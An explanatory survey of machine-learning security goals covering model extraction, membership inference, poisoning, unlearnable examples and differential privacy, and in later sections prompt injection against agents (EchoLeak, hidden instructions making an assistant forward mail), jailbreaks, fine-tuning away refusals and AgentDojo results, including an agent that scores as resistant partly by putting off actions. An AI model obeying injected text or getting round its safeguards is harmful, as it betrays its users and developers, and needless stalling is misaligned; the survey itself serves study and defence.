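Copying a model, which breaches its confidentiality, can sometimes make it easier to recover private training data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. They used an earlier attack called model inversion, which searches for the image that the model assigns most confidently to a particular person. Without access to the model's parameters, this attack took about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or more than 800,000 for all 40. They instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model and then ran the inversion on their own computer, which recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries.

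For a single face, however, stealing the model first would not have helped, because copying it took twice as many queries as attacking it directly. The example also favours inversion, which exposes people here because each class is one person. Papernot and colleagues point out that inversion recovers an average of the images in a class rather than a specific training image. Inverting the hospital's model would therefore give something like an average image of a diseased lung.

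Having the parameters also makes it easier to extract text. Ahmed and colleagues describe an earlier study that reproduced nearly all of the same *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can download. The researchers could choose how the model selected each word, which commercial services do not allow. But the 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was extracted while that model's parameters were secret, so extraction does not require stealing the model. The census model shows that stealing a model does not guarantee extraction.

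Confidentiality attacks help privacy attacks more than the reverse. Someone who obtains most of the training data can train a substitute for the model, as Papernot and colleagues note, but this takes far more data than one patient's scan.

Each goal can fail without the other. The example in the lower left of the table below is invented.

| | Privacy violated | Privacy intact |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality violated | An outsider extracts a patient's scan from the vendor's secret model | A researcher finds the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, or copies a model trained entirely on artificial data |
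| Confidentiality intact | A public model, trained on public posts, repeats a post about an illness that its author has since deleted | A public model reproduces a published novel |

Tramèr and colleagues provide a real example of an attack that breaches confidentiality but not privacy. Several of the models they copied exactly were trained on datasets they had generated themselves, so the data contained no information about real people.

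### Defences

A defence against confidentiality attacks often doesn't help against privacy attacks, and vice versa, so the two goals are less close than their pairing suggests. The table's entries follow from how each defence works, except the figure of 100, which comes from experiments by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | A rival copies the model through its answers | A clinician checks whether an acquaintance's scan was in the training set | The vendor reads new scans |
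|---|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | No effect | Limits how well the attack can work | No effect |
| A cap on queries per account | Slows it down | Little effect, since one query may be enough | No effect |
| Returning labels without probabilities | Up to 100 times as many queries | Gives the attacker less to compare | No effect |
| Computing on encrypted scans, or in sealed hardware | No effect | No effect | Prevents it, if the technology works |

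Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, but the equations for copying a model work for any values of the weights. If the vendor adds noise to w₁ during training and gets 0.83 instead of 0.80, the rival will recover 0.83 from its three queries, which matches the product the vendor sells exactly.

Adding noise to each answer would make every value of t in the equations slightly wrong. The rival could reduce this error by repeating each query and averaging the answers. If the noise is independent each time, 100 repetitions reduce its typical size to a tenth. This kind of noise therefore means that copying takes more queries, but it does not prevent copying, and it also makes the clinicians' answers less accurate.

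Training with differential privacy stops the theft of a model from becoming a serious breach of privacy, although it does nothing to keep the vendor's model confidential. The guarantee limits what anyone can learn about any patient from the released parameters, whether they query the model through a server or have their own copy.

Encryption has nearly the opposite strengths. Ordinary encryption protects scans on the network and on disk, but the server has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Some newer methods compute directly on the encrypted numbers, and some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Either would let the hospital use the model without trusting the vendor not to look at its scans. But the clinician must eventually see the model's answer, which is the same probability as before. Three such answers still determine the small model's three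 parameters, and an unusually confident answer still suggests that a scan was in the training set.

A version of differential privacy also protects people who distrust the owner. Papernot and colleagues describe randomised response, in which each user gives the true answer with some probability and a random one otherwise. For example, patients might toss a coin before telling the vendor whether they smoke. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If 30% of them smoke, about 40% will say "yes", and the vendor can estimate the true share from that without knowing whether any particular patient answered honestly. A browser's developers have used the method to collect statistics on how people use the program.

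The method works because the developers wanted only a total. But the hospital needs a diagnosis for each patient, and adding enough random noise to a scan to hide the patient's condition from the vendor would also hide it from the model.

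## Are the links between goals stronger within the pairs or across them?

The links across the pairs are at least as strong as those within them. Paired goals often share a target, which is the main reason Papernot and colleagues gave for pairing them. But some of the best-measured cases of one attack making another easier involve goals from different pairs, as do the closest mathematical connections. Papernot and colleagues themselves mention one link across the pairs, in which an attacker can build a substitute for a model and test inputs on it before sending them to the victim.

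### Copying a model in order to fool it

The rival copied the vendor's model to have a product of his own, but a copy is also useful to the outside clinic that alters healthy patients' scans. The clinic needs the smallest change that raises a probability above 0.5, which is much easier to find with the model's parameters. It doesn't know them, but it can search on its own copy and hope that the altered scan also misleads the original. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar errors.

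Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a model on MetaMind, a service that trained and hosted models for customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a neural network on them without revealing its design. The network was 94.97% accurate and returned only a label for each query. The team had it label 150 other digit images and trained a substitute on the results. They then made new images by changing existing ones in the directions that most affected the substitute's output, had the network label them and trained the substitute again. After six rounds, they altered 10,000 test images to mislead the substitute. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them.

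The substitute classified only 81.2% of ordinary test images correctly. Another substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached just 67%. That is too inaccurate for a digit reader anyone could sell, but the images designed on it still fooled MetaMind's network 78.72% of the time. In a separate test on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes was about as useful as the other two, if not more so. An attacker who wants to mislead a model therefore needs a much smaller breach of confidentiality than one who wants to steal its commercial value.

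The same approach produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports the same two rates with only 800 queries. The researchers had created all of these models in their own accounts, and the models are now ten years old. The changes to the MetaMind images were also fairly large, up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, although the researchers judged that people could still read the digits.

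Copying a model can also help an attacker defeat a defence of the original. Some defences make a model's gradients (the directions in which its output changes fastest) useless to an attacker. Papernot (2018) explains in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that the attacker can search for an attack on a different model, whose gradients are still informative, and then use it against the original. He concludes that keeping a model's design secret does little for its security. This conclusion counts against Barreno and colleagues' early advice to hide information from attackers who probe a finished system.

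A technique normally used to attack integrity can also help protect confidentiality. An owner who fears theft can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret trigger, then check whether a competitor's product gives the same answer. This method, called watermarking, is a backdoor that the owner plants in their own model. Papernot thought in 2018 that the thief had the advantage, because removing such a trigger was often easier than inserting one that lasts.

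### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Poisoning is normally an attack on integrity or availability. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) used it to attack privacy. They started from the old computer security principle that there is no privacy without integrity, and asked whether someone who can write to a training set can use that ability to read other people's records in it.

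For one simple type of model, the answer is yes with certainty. Suppose the vendor's model labels a scan by majority vote of the three most similar scans in its training set. A clinician has a copy of his acquaintance's scan, which shows disease, and wants to know whether the vendor trained on it. He adds three records to the training set: the scan with the correct label, the same scan labelled "healthy", and a nearly identical scan also labelled "healthy". He then asks the model to label the original scan.

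| | The three most similar training scans | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The acquaintance's record is in the training set | Two exact copies labelled "diseased", one labelled "healthy" | Diseased |
| It is not | One exact copy labelled "diseased", one labelled "healthy", and the near-copy labelled "healthy" | Healthy |

The poisoned records balance the vote so evenly that the acquaintance's own record decides it. Adding many correct copies would have the opposite effect, because the model would then be confident about the scan with or without the acquaintance's record.

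Mislabelled copies have a similar influence on neural networks, though these don't count votes. The copies train the network to label the scan as healthy, so a correctly labelled record becomes an exception that noticeably changes the network's behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 250 randomly chosen images from CIFAR-10, using networks each trained on about 25,000 images, and ran similar tests on other data.

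| What the team measured | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 7% | 59%, with 8 mislabelled copies per image |
| The same, for the 5% of images that were hardest to attack | 0.1% | 43%, with 4 copies |
| False-positive rate when the attack finds half of all members | 24% | 0.05% |
| Median guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text | 9,018 | 230, with 64 poisoned sentences |

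For example, without poisoning, networks that had trained on a particular image of a ship were between 99.99% and 100% confident of its label, and the others were between 99.98% and 100% confident, so the two groups were almost impossible to tell apart. After 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% in the first group and from 0% to 2.4% in the second. An attacker who sees a confidence of 10% can then be fairly sure that the original image was in the training set.

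Poisoning also lets the attack use less computation, because it can replace the reference models that strong membership inference normally needs. With 16 mislabelled copies per image, Tramèr and colleagues identified 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using a single confidence threshold and no reference models. Without poisoning, the same method did no better than guessing.

The targeted attack requires the attacker to know the record, at least approximately, before training. Another version requires no particular target but needs much more data. Suppose two hospitals train a model together, using cryptography so that neither sees the other's scans. If one hospital gives all its scans the same label, the other's records become easier to identify. In a test where the attacker supplied half of the training data, this cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight.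 The cryptography would still work as designed, because the dishonest hospital follows the protocol and only chooses bad data.

Later researchers removed some of the attack's requirements. *Chameleon* (2023) adapts it to services that return labels without probabilities. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model before others train it on their own data. This increased privacy leakage even for records the attacker had not targeted, whereas in *Truth Serum* such records were no easier to identify than before.

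Poisoning can also work against membership inference. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models' training data so that existing membership tests gave wrong answers about chosen texts and performed well below random guessing. They also derived a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to such poisoning. This makes the tests less reliable for a writer who hopes to prove that a company trained on her work. The link between integrity and privacy is therefore strong, but poisoning can either help or hinder privacy attacks, depending on the poisoner's aim.

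### Photographs that teach a model nothing

People can also poison their own data to protect themselves. Someone who posts photographs online for friends may not want a company to train a face-recognition system on them. Confidentiality offers no protection because the photographs are public, but the person can make them useless for training.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, do this by adding faint noise to each image. In the notation used for the hospital's model, they look for

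δ* = the δ that minimises loss(h(x + δ, θ), y), with no pixel value changing by more than 8/255

A model learns almost nothing from an image whose loss is already close to zero. The method alternates between finding the noise and training the model that helps find it.

Evasion uses nearly the same calculation in reverse, since an attacker often looks for a small δ that maximizes the same loss. By the strict test of a shared method (the same permitted changes and search procedure, with a different score), this privacy protection is closer to an integrity attack than model extraction is to membership inference. The main difference is that the protection changes training images, while evasion changes images at the time of use.

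On CIFAR-10, adding the noise to every training image reduced a network's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, where guessing would give 10%. The results are quite different when only some of the images have the noise.

| Share of images with noise | Accuracy after training on all images | Accuracy after training only on the images without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
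| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The protected images added little to what the network learned from the others, which is what their owners want, but they didn't stop anybody from training a good model. In a more realistic test, Huang, Ma and colleagues protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The trained system recognised new photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a related system that decides whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the 50, because it had learned to compare faces by training on the other 10,525 people.

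Mengying Zhang, Xiaoyu Xia and colleagues (2026) call this technique "availability poisoning" in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*. The name fits the method, but it is less clear that anyone loses availability as Papernot and colleagues use the term. They mean availability to legitimate users, and a company that trains on photographs without permission arguably isn't a legitimate user.

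The protection has turned out to be fragile. Owners have to add the noise before they post a photograph and can't improve it afterwards, but the company can choose its training method later. Huang, Ma and colleagues found that adversarial training, a defence against evasion, restored accuracy to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) proposed noise designed to withstand it. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues tested models already trained on another large image collection, which is how many developers start. On CIFAR-10, the original noise lowered such a network's accuracy from 84.10% to 61.82%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, it lowered accuracy only from 55.73% to 55.53%. Their own noise lowered accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100, but future training methods may defeat that too.

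Mengying Zhang and colleagues found that even successful protection tends to be shallow, because small changes to the parameters of a network trained on protected images recovered much of its accuracy on ordinary ones. When they tried to make trained networks forget the protected images, this second privacy measure sometimes partly undid the first by making it easier for membership inference to identify the clean originals. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) point out in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* that owners don't know what task a company will train for, and noise that works for one task may not work for another.

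Stronger noise might harm innocent people. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a model trained on the clean half of a dataset was 91.16% accurate, but adding unlearnable images to the training data reduced accuracy to 69.68%. If a hospital unknowingly collected such images, its patients would get worse diagnoses because other people had protected their privacy. That would be an availability attack on the hospital in the ordinary sense, whatever the images' owners intended.

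### Defences that help one goal and hurt another

Song, Shokri and Mittal found that adversarial training, a defense against evasion, can also weaken privacy by increasing membership leakage. In this method, the developer finds misleading versions of each training image and trains the model to answer correctly on those as well. Leakage probably increases because the model has to fit a small region around every training record, not just the record itself. This gives each record more influence, so members stand out more clearly from similar records that the model never saw.

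Other defences help both goals by reducing the influence of individual records. Papernot describes one called PATE. Suppose the vendor divides its 1,000 patients into 100 groups of ten, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote on a new scan. One patient's record can change at most one vote. A result of 90 votes to 10 therefore doesn't reveal much about any one patient, and adding noise to the count makes this privacy guarantee precise. For the same reason, an attacker who poisons five records can change at most five votes. Papernot also reports that releasing an answer only when the models strongly agree improved both accuracy and privacy. However, each model has far fewer patients to learn from.

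Tramèr and colleagues tested a cruder defense than differential privacy, a cap on how much any one record's loss can affect training. A moderate cap greatly weakened their poisoning attack but barely affected ordinary membership inference. A much tighter cap reduced ordinary membership inference nearly to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still increase the attack's success up to threefold. They expect differential privacy to prevent the attack because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one.

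Lecuyer and co-workers applied the mathematics of differential privacy to evasion. They treated the pixels of one image, instead of the patients in a training set, as the records whose influence to limit. Their model adds random noise while it processes an image and averages each label's score over that noise. If δ = 0, a small change to the image can multiply or divide each average score by at most e^ε.

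Suppose a scan scores 0.8 for "healthy" and 0.2 for "diseased", and ε = 0.5 for all changes up to a certain size. At worst, such a change lowers the "healthy" score to 0.8/1.65, or about 0.49, and raises the "diseased" score to 0.2 × 1.65, or about 0.33. "Healthy" still has the higher score, so no change within the limit can alter the diagnosis. This calculation covers every attack within the limit, while an evasion test can only show that the attacks somebody tried have failed.

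However, the certificate does not protect anyone's privacy. It limits how much pixels can influence one answer, but it does not limit how much the parameters depend on any patient's data. The same mathematical tool can provide both integrity and privacy here, but a vendor who wants both guarantees has to apply it separately for each.

### Robust estimates and private estimates

The connection is closer for poisoning. An estimate is robust if an attacker who replaces a few records can't move it far. Robustness therefore limits the influence of individual records, as differential privacy does. Hopkins and co-workers, and separately Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, showed how to convert robust estimators into private ones without losing much accuracy. Conversions in the other direction also exist.

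For example, suppose the vendor wants to publish the typical age of eleven patients, who are 31, 38, 44, 49, 52, 55, 58, 61, 67, 73 and 80. The mean is 55.3, but an attacker who replaces the last age with 1,000 raises it to 138.9. The median is 55, and an attacker who replaces two records can move it only as far as 49 or 61.

The median is robust but not private, because publishing "55" reveals that one of the patients is exactly 55. To make it private, the vendor scores each possible age by how many records somebody would have to replace to make that age the median.

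| Possible answer | Records to replace |
|---|---|
| 55 | 0 |
| 52–54 or 56–58 | 1 |
| 49–51 or 59–61 | 2 |
| 44–48 or 62–67 | 3 |

Further ages need up to six replacements. The vendor then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight, e^(−ε × score/2). Replacing one patient changes every score by at most 1, so it changes each weight, and the total of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An answer's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is differential privacy with δ = 0.

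The result is accurate because the median is robust. Moving the median far from 55 takes many replacements, so ages far from 55 get little weight. With ε = 2 and possible ages from 0 to 120, the published figure falls between 49 and 61 about 79% of the time. Eleven patients is a very small dataset, and with a hundred patients of each age, the same procedure would return 55 almost every time. The mean would be much harder to treat this way, because one replacement can change it to almost anything, so every wrong answer would score only 1.

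Conversely, a private estimator is robust, but only if it is already very reliable. Suppose a private estimator with ε = 1 is badly wrong once in a million runs. Replacing one record multiplies that probability by at most e, so an attacker who replaces ten can raise it to at most e¹⁰ in a million, or about 2.2%. With fourteen replacements, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the attacker.

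Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou showed that for problems with few unknown quantities, the lowest error a private estimator can achieve is essentially the same as the lowest error a robust one can achieve when an attacker corrupts about 1/ε records. If δ = 0, this holds only when the range of possible answers is limited. The general method for converting a robust estimator into a private one may take far too much computation, since it involves calculating how many records would have to change to produce each possible answer, but Hopkins and co-workers found efficient versions for some important problems.

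These results come closer to a strict duality than either of the pairs that Papernot and colleagues named, because they include quantitative arguments in both directions. They are still not a strict duality, since swapping "robust" and "private" in a true statement can make it false. For example, the ordinary median is robust but not private, and the conversion replaces it with a different procedure. The results also cover only part of each goal. Integrity here means resistance to poisoning, so the theorems don't cover scans altered at the time of use, and they apply to statistical estimates, not large neural networks.

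### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Computer security has an older and stricter duality between confidentiality and integrity. In the 1970s, Bell and LaPadula wrote rules to keep secrets in systems whose files and programs have different levels of secrecy. Biba then reversed the rules to protect integrity. With only two levels, High and Low, the two sets of rules are as follows.

| Action | Bell-LaPadula (High means secret) | Biba (High means trustworthy) |
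|---|---|---|
| A High program reads a Low file | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A Low program reads a High file | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A High program writes to a Low file | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A Low program writes to a High file | Allowed | Forbidden |

Bell-LaPadula lets information move up but not down, so secrets never reach a public file. Biba lets it move down but not up, so unreliable information never reaches a trustworthy file. Swapping "High" and "Low" in either column gives the other column. Any statement that follows from one set of rules alone therefore has a counterpart that follows from the other, as a strict duality requires.

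The hospital would need separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. A scan from an outside clinic is secret, because it shows a patient's illness, but not very trustworthy, because the clinic may have altered it. If the vendor used one label for both, the two sets of rules together would forbid all movement between levels.

This duality is between two sets of rules about where information may go, and an attack that breaks one set doesn't necessarily break the other. Real systems also need exceptions to these rules. The vendor's model depends on secret records, so a strict reading of Bell-LaPadula would forbid it from sending a diagnosis to anyone who isn't cleared to see those records. The rules don't specify how much each permitted answer may reveal, which is the main problem that differential privacy addresses. Neither set covers availability, so switching off a server breaks neither.

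The idea has returned with language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as searching files or sending emails. Costa and colleagues (2025) track confidentiality and integrity labels through such agents. The labels combine in opposite ways, as Biba's reversal implies. If an agent reads a public web page and a secret letter, whatever it writes next counts as secret, because it may contain part of the letter. If the agent reads a trusted instruction and a stranger's email, its output counts as untrusted, because the email may have influenced it.

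EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed untrusted text to influence the model and secret text to leave through a link. A rule that forbids untrusted text from triggering an outside request would block the attack, and so would a rule that forbids secret text from leaving in one. Neither rule requires the model to recognise a malicious email. But ordinary office work constantly mixes private documents with outside messages, so strict rules would also block many things users want their assistant to do.

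### Confidentiality against availability

Hansen, Jensen and Rost pair goals differently, so that the two goals in each pair are in tension. Their six data-protection goals are the classical triad plus unlinkability (nobody can connect data about a person across settings), transparency (people can find out what happens to their data) and intervenability (they can have it corrected, deleted or blocked). The examples below are from the hospital.

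| Opposing goals | How they conflict |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality and availability | Locking the scans away from the network protects them from intruders but also delays the emergency department |
| Integrity and intervenability | A record that nobody can alter is safe from tampering, but the patient can't have a mistake removed |
| Unlinkability and transparency | A detailed log lets a patient see who opened her file, but it also connects her visits to different clinics |

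Confidentiality therefore has a different partner in each scheme: privacy for Papernot and colleagues, integrity in Biba's rules, and availability here.

Pairs of opposing goals may be the most useful to a system designer, because they show a defence's side effects. A cap on queries makes the vendor's model harder to copy, but on a busy night it also stops clinicians from getting results. The grouping by Papernot and colleagues doesn't show that conflict, since it puts confidentiality and availability in different pairs and doesn't describe how they affect each other.

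## Do the four goals still cover language models and agents?

The four goals still cover most attacks on language models and agents, but grouping them into two pairs works poorly for these systems, because an attacker can use prompt injection to pursue any of the four. The hardest case to classify is a user who gets a chatbot to help him do something harmful, because the system leaks nothing, stays online and gives him what he asked for.

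### Recent schemes with three goals

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks into availability, integrity and privacy. They explain that people in computer security usually prefer the word "confidentiality", but that machine learning researchers have tended to use "privacy" both for attacks on a model's secrecy and for attacks that expose its training data. They don't argue that confidentiality and privacy are the same goal, and they divide privacy attacks into attacks on data and attacks on the model, which include model extraction.

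Using one label for confidentiality and privacy can be misleading. Developers give language models standing instructions, called a system prompt, which may be a commercial secret. Vassilev and colleagues report that for some combinations of model and dataset, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60% of these prompts. They classify this as a privacy compromise, although system prompts usually contain no personal information.

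Predictive systems, such as the hospital's model, only classify or estimate. For generative systems, which produce text or images, NIST (2025) adds a fourth goal, misuse. The list again has four goals, but not the same four that Papernot and colleagues chose. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition is still the current one.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also use three goals. Their table lists each attack under only one goal, with five under privacy, including model extraction, and five under integrity, including jailbreaks. It lists none under availability, although the text mentions inputs designed to exhaust a system's resources.

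Wang and Luan use the three goals as a secondary classification. Their main scheme is based on the direction of influence between data and models. Poisoning goes from data to a model, membership inference from a model to data, and model extraction from one model to another. They use this scheme to trace how one attack or defence affects the next, which a list of goals doesn't show. For example, they report that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy. They also describe a defence in which the owner hides signals in the model's answers, so that a copy trained on those answers acquires a backdoor.

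### What the NIST index shows about the pairs

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy introduced an index that lists attack methods under each goal and gives them identifiers. Vassilev's slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025) list its uses: precise references to attacks and mitigations, software that checks compliance, future programming interfaces, university courses and a more readable document. The index was designed for reference, not as a theory of how the goals are related.

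It can still serve as a rough test of the claim that integrity and availability belong together. If they do, they should share more methods with each other than either shares with privacy. The counts below come from comparing the names in the index and are not NIST's own.

| Goals compared | Shared methods, predictive systems | Shared methods, generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and integrity | 2 (clean-label poisoning, model poisoning) | 3 (data poisoning, direct and indirect prompt injection) |
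| Availability and privacy | 0 | 2 (direct and indirect prompt injection) |
| Integrity and privacy | 0 | 3 (direct and indirect prompt injection, backdoor poisoning) |

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples but doesn't control their labels. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. A direct prompt injection comes from the system's user, while an indirect one comes from a third party who hides it in something the system will read.

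For predictive systems, the index lists four availability methods, seven integrity methods and four privacy methods. Only availability and integrity share any methods, which fits the claim that they form a pair. For generative systems, it lists three availability methods, six integrity methods and nine privacy methods. All three availability methods also appear under integrity, which again fits the claim, but integrity also shares three methods with privacy. The index can't be used to test whether confidentiality and privacy form a pair, because it merges confidentiality into privacy.

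The count depends heavily on how NIST divides and names the methods. Model poisoning has separate identifiers under availability and integrity, so counting by identifier would leave only one shared method for predictive systems. If NIST grouped all poisoning into one method and all evasion into another, availability and integrity would each have two methods and share one of them.

The names also help to explain the zeros. "Poisoning" describes what an attacker does, so it can appear under several goals, while "membership inference" describes what he learns and could hardly appear outside privacy. Tramèr and colleagues had shown by 2022 that poisoning can expose other people's records, but the predictive part of the index has no entry for poisoning under privacy. A zero therefore means only that the index lists no shared method, and one may still exist. Some entries may also change, because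 Vassilev and colleagues have a correction pending to the page that contains the whole predictive list and the start of the generative one.

### One channel for data and instructions

The overlap in the generative list is more than an accident of naming. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can try to pass it off as instructions. He can then change his goal by changing what the text asks for. They give examples of indirect injection for each of their three main goals:

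- Availability: the text tells the model to carry out a slow task before answering, or tells a chatbot that it may not use its search tool.
- Integrity: the text makes the model summarise a source wrongly, hide a source, or recommend a fraudulent product.
- Privacy: the text makes an email assistant forward messages to the attacker, or makes a chatbot coax its user into revealing his name.

Forwarded messages can breach confidentiality as well as privacy, as EchoLeak could have done with a company's documents.

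This nearly meets the strict test of a shared method, because the attacker changes little except his goal. Vassilev and colleagues cite a framework called Phantom that can craft a single poisoned document for any of several goals. The experiments on jamming retrieval systems showed that text designed for one goal doesn't always work well for another. Even so, an attacker who moves from integrity to privacy here has much less to relearn than one who moves from fooling an image classifier to identifying its training records.

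### Misuse

Suppose a user gets a public chatbot to write malware, even though the chatbot's developer trained it to refuse. Model developers often call this a jailbreak. No secret has leaked, other users still get their answers, and the malware works as requested.

The jailbreak is an integrity violation under Papernot and colleagues' definition, because the attacker induced behaviour of his choosing. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation of a generative system as one that forces it to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce what the attacker wants. The jailbreak meets that definition too, because refusing the attacker's request was one of the chatbot's objectives. Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking as a technique for integrity attacks by indirect injection. Wang and Luan classify jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning as integrity attacks without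 further discussion.

Some jailbreak methods also resemble earlier attacks. These jailbreaks are found by automatically searching for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. Vassilev and colleagues trace these searches to earlier attacks on text classifiers, and note that text found on an open model can also work on a closed one, much as adversarial images made for one model can fool another. A jailbreak that gets past a safety filter also fits Barreno and colleagues' older definition of an integrity attack.

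The first argument for a separate goal is that jailbreaks harm different people than most integrity attacks do. In most integrity attacks, somebody relies on an output that the attacker has corrupted. When the outside clinic alters a scan, for example, it misleads the radiologist and the patient. A jailbreak harms outsiders, such as the people whose computers the software will attack, without misleading anyone who reads the answer. These victims may have no connection to the system or its data.

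A second argument comes from fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a model's parameters can train away its refusals and run the altered copy on their own machine. The original model is unchanged, and the copy behaves as its operator intends. Calling this an integrity attack is a stretch, because the attacker owns and operates the altered system, yet the original developer's restrictions have failed.

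Misuse also calls for some different remedies. Vassilev and colleagues discuss removing dangerous material from the training data, making models forget harmful knowledge, watermarking output so it can be traced, and making society more resilient, for instance by using AI to find and repair software flaws. These could reduce the harm from a jailbreak but would do little for a patient whose scan an attacker had altered.

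NIST may also separate misuse in its incident-response advice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This split supports keeping misuse apart from other attacks, but it doesn't make misuse a distinct goal because it would group misuse with accidents.

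The case for a separate goal seems stronger if the list is meant to describe what attackers want. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get malicious software would be just as happy with a model that had never been trained to refuse. An analyst can record the jailbreak as an attack on the safeguard's integrity, but for the attacker, defeating the safeguard is only a means of getting the software.

NIST defines misuse enablement as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed, so the definition doesn't cover a system whose owner imposes none, however dangerous its answers are. Saltzer and Schroeder's owner-based definition of "unauthorized" has a similar weakness. Vassilev and colleagues chose NIST's definition because the techniques for defeating restrictions are often similar whatever the restrictions forbid, which lets them classify the attacks without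 deciding which uses are harmful.

The scope of the misuse category is still changing. The first edition of the taxonomy called it "abuse", and Vassilev told SC Media (*NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*) that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of attacks and to match other standards. SC Media lists jailbreaks, data poisoning and the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning under misuse. The index lists only prompt injection, so a count based on it understates the overlap in methods between misuse and the other goals.

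### How AgentDojo measures hijacking and lost work

An agent can fail its user in two ways after a prompt injection: by doing what the attacker wants, or by not doing what the user wants. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used test that measures both. An agent works on ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with simulated tools, and some of the material the tools return contains an attacker's instruction. The original set had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. *SecOPD* (2026) used a later version, which has 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task, and describes its three measures:

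- Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no injection.
- Utility under attack is the share it completes when there is one.
- Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent completes the attacker's task.

The second and third measures can overlap. In an invented example, a clinician asks an assistant to book an appointment, and a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient list to an outsider. The table gives the outcomes of 100 runs.

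| | Appointment booked | Appointment not booked |
|---|---|---|
| Patient list sent | 6 | 4 |
| Patient list not sent | 70 | 20 |

The attack success rate is 10% and utility under attack is 76%. If the assistant books 90% of appointments when the letters contain no injections, the injections lower that rate by 14 percentage points. In most of the runs where the booking failed, the attack failed too.

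The attack success rate most closely measures integrity, although the attacker's chosen action may also breach confidentiality or privacy, as sending the patient list does. The fall in utility most closely measures availability, in the broad sense of meaningful output when users need it. But this fall is a side effect, because the attacker in this test wants the agent to take an action and isn't trying to stop it from working. An agent could therefore do well on AgentDojo and still be easy to jam.

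A defence can reduce attack success but make an agent much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model on which the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a filter. PIGuard reduced that rate to 0.0%, but utility without any attack fell by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the test generated new attacks against the defended system, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the standard attack had achieved with no filter.

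An agent can also score well on resistance to attacks by doing very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's action under its default instructions. In the records of its work, it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, so that inaction would not be counted as resistance.

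An agent can also complete more of its user's tasks when it is under attack. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained a program to write injections and tried them on Gemini 2.0 Flash, by then an old model. Attack success rose from 8.01% with the best standard attack to 39.62%, and completion of user tasks rose from 33.93% to 64.81%. The model completed only 47.42% with no attack, so a user who judged the agent by whether the work got done would have seen an improvement.

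An attack's success also depends on how much freedom the user gives the agent. On the banking tasks in *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request.

Current models do very well against standard attacks, which have a fixed target unrelated to the user's request. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on AgentDojo tasks. Standard attacks succeeded on the first try between 0.0% and 2.2% of the time. The team also tested what it calls near-target attacks, which aim for something that resembles a legitimate result. Those meant to produce an incorrect result succeeded between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time, by the team's own success checks.

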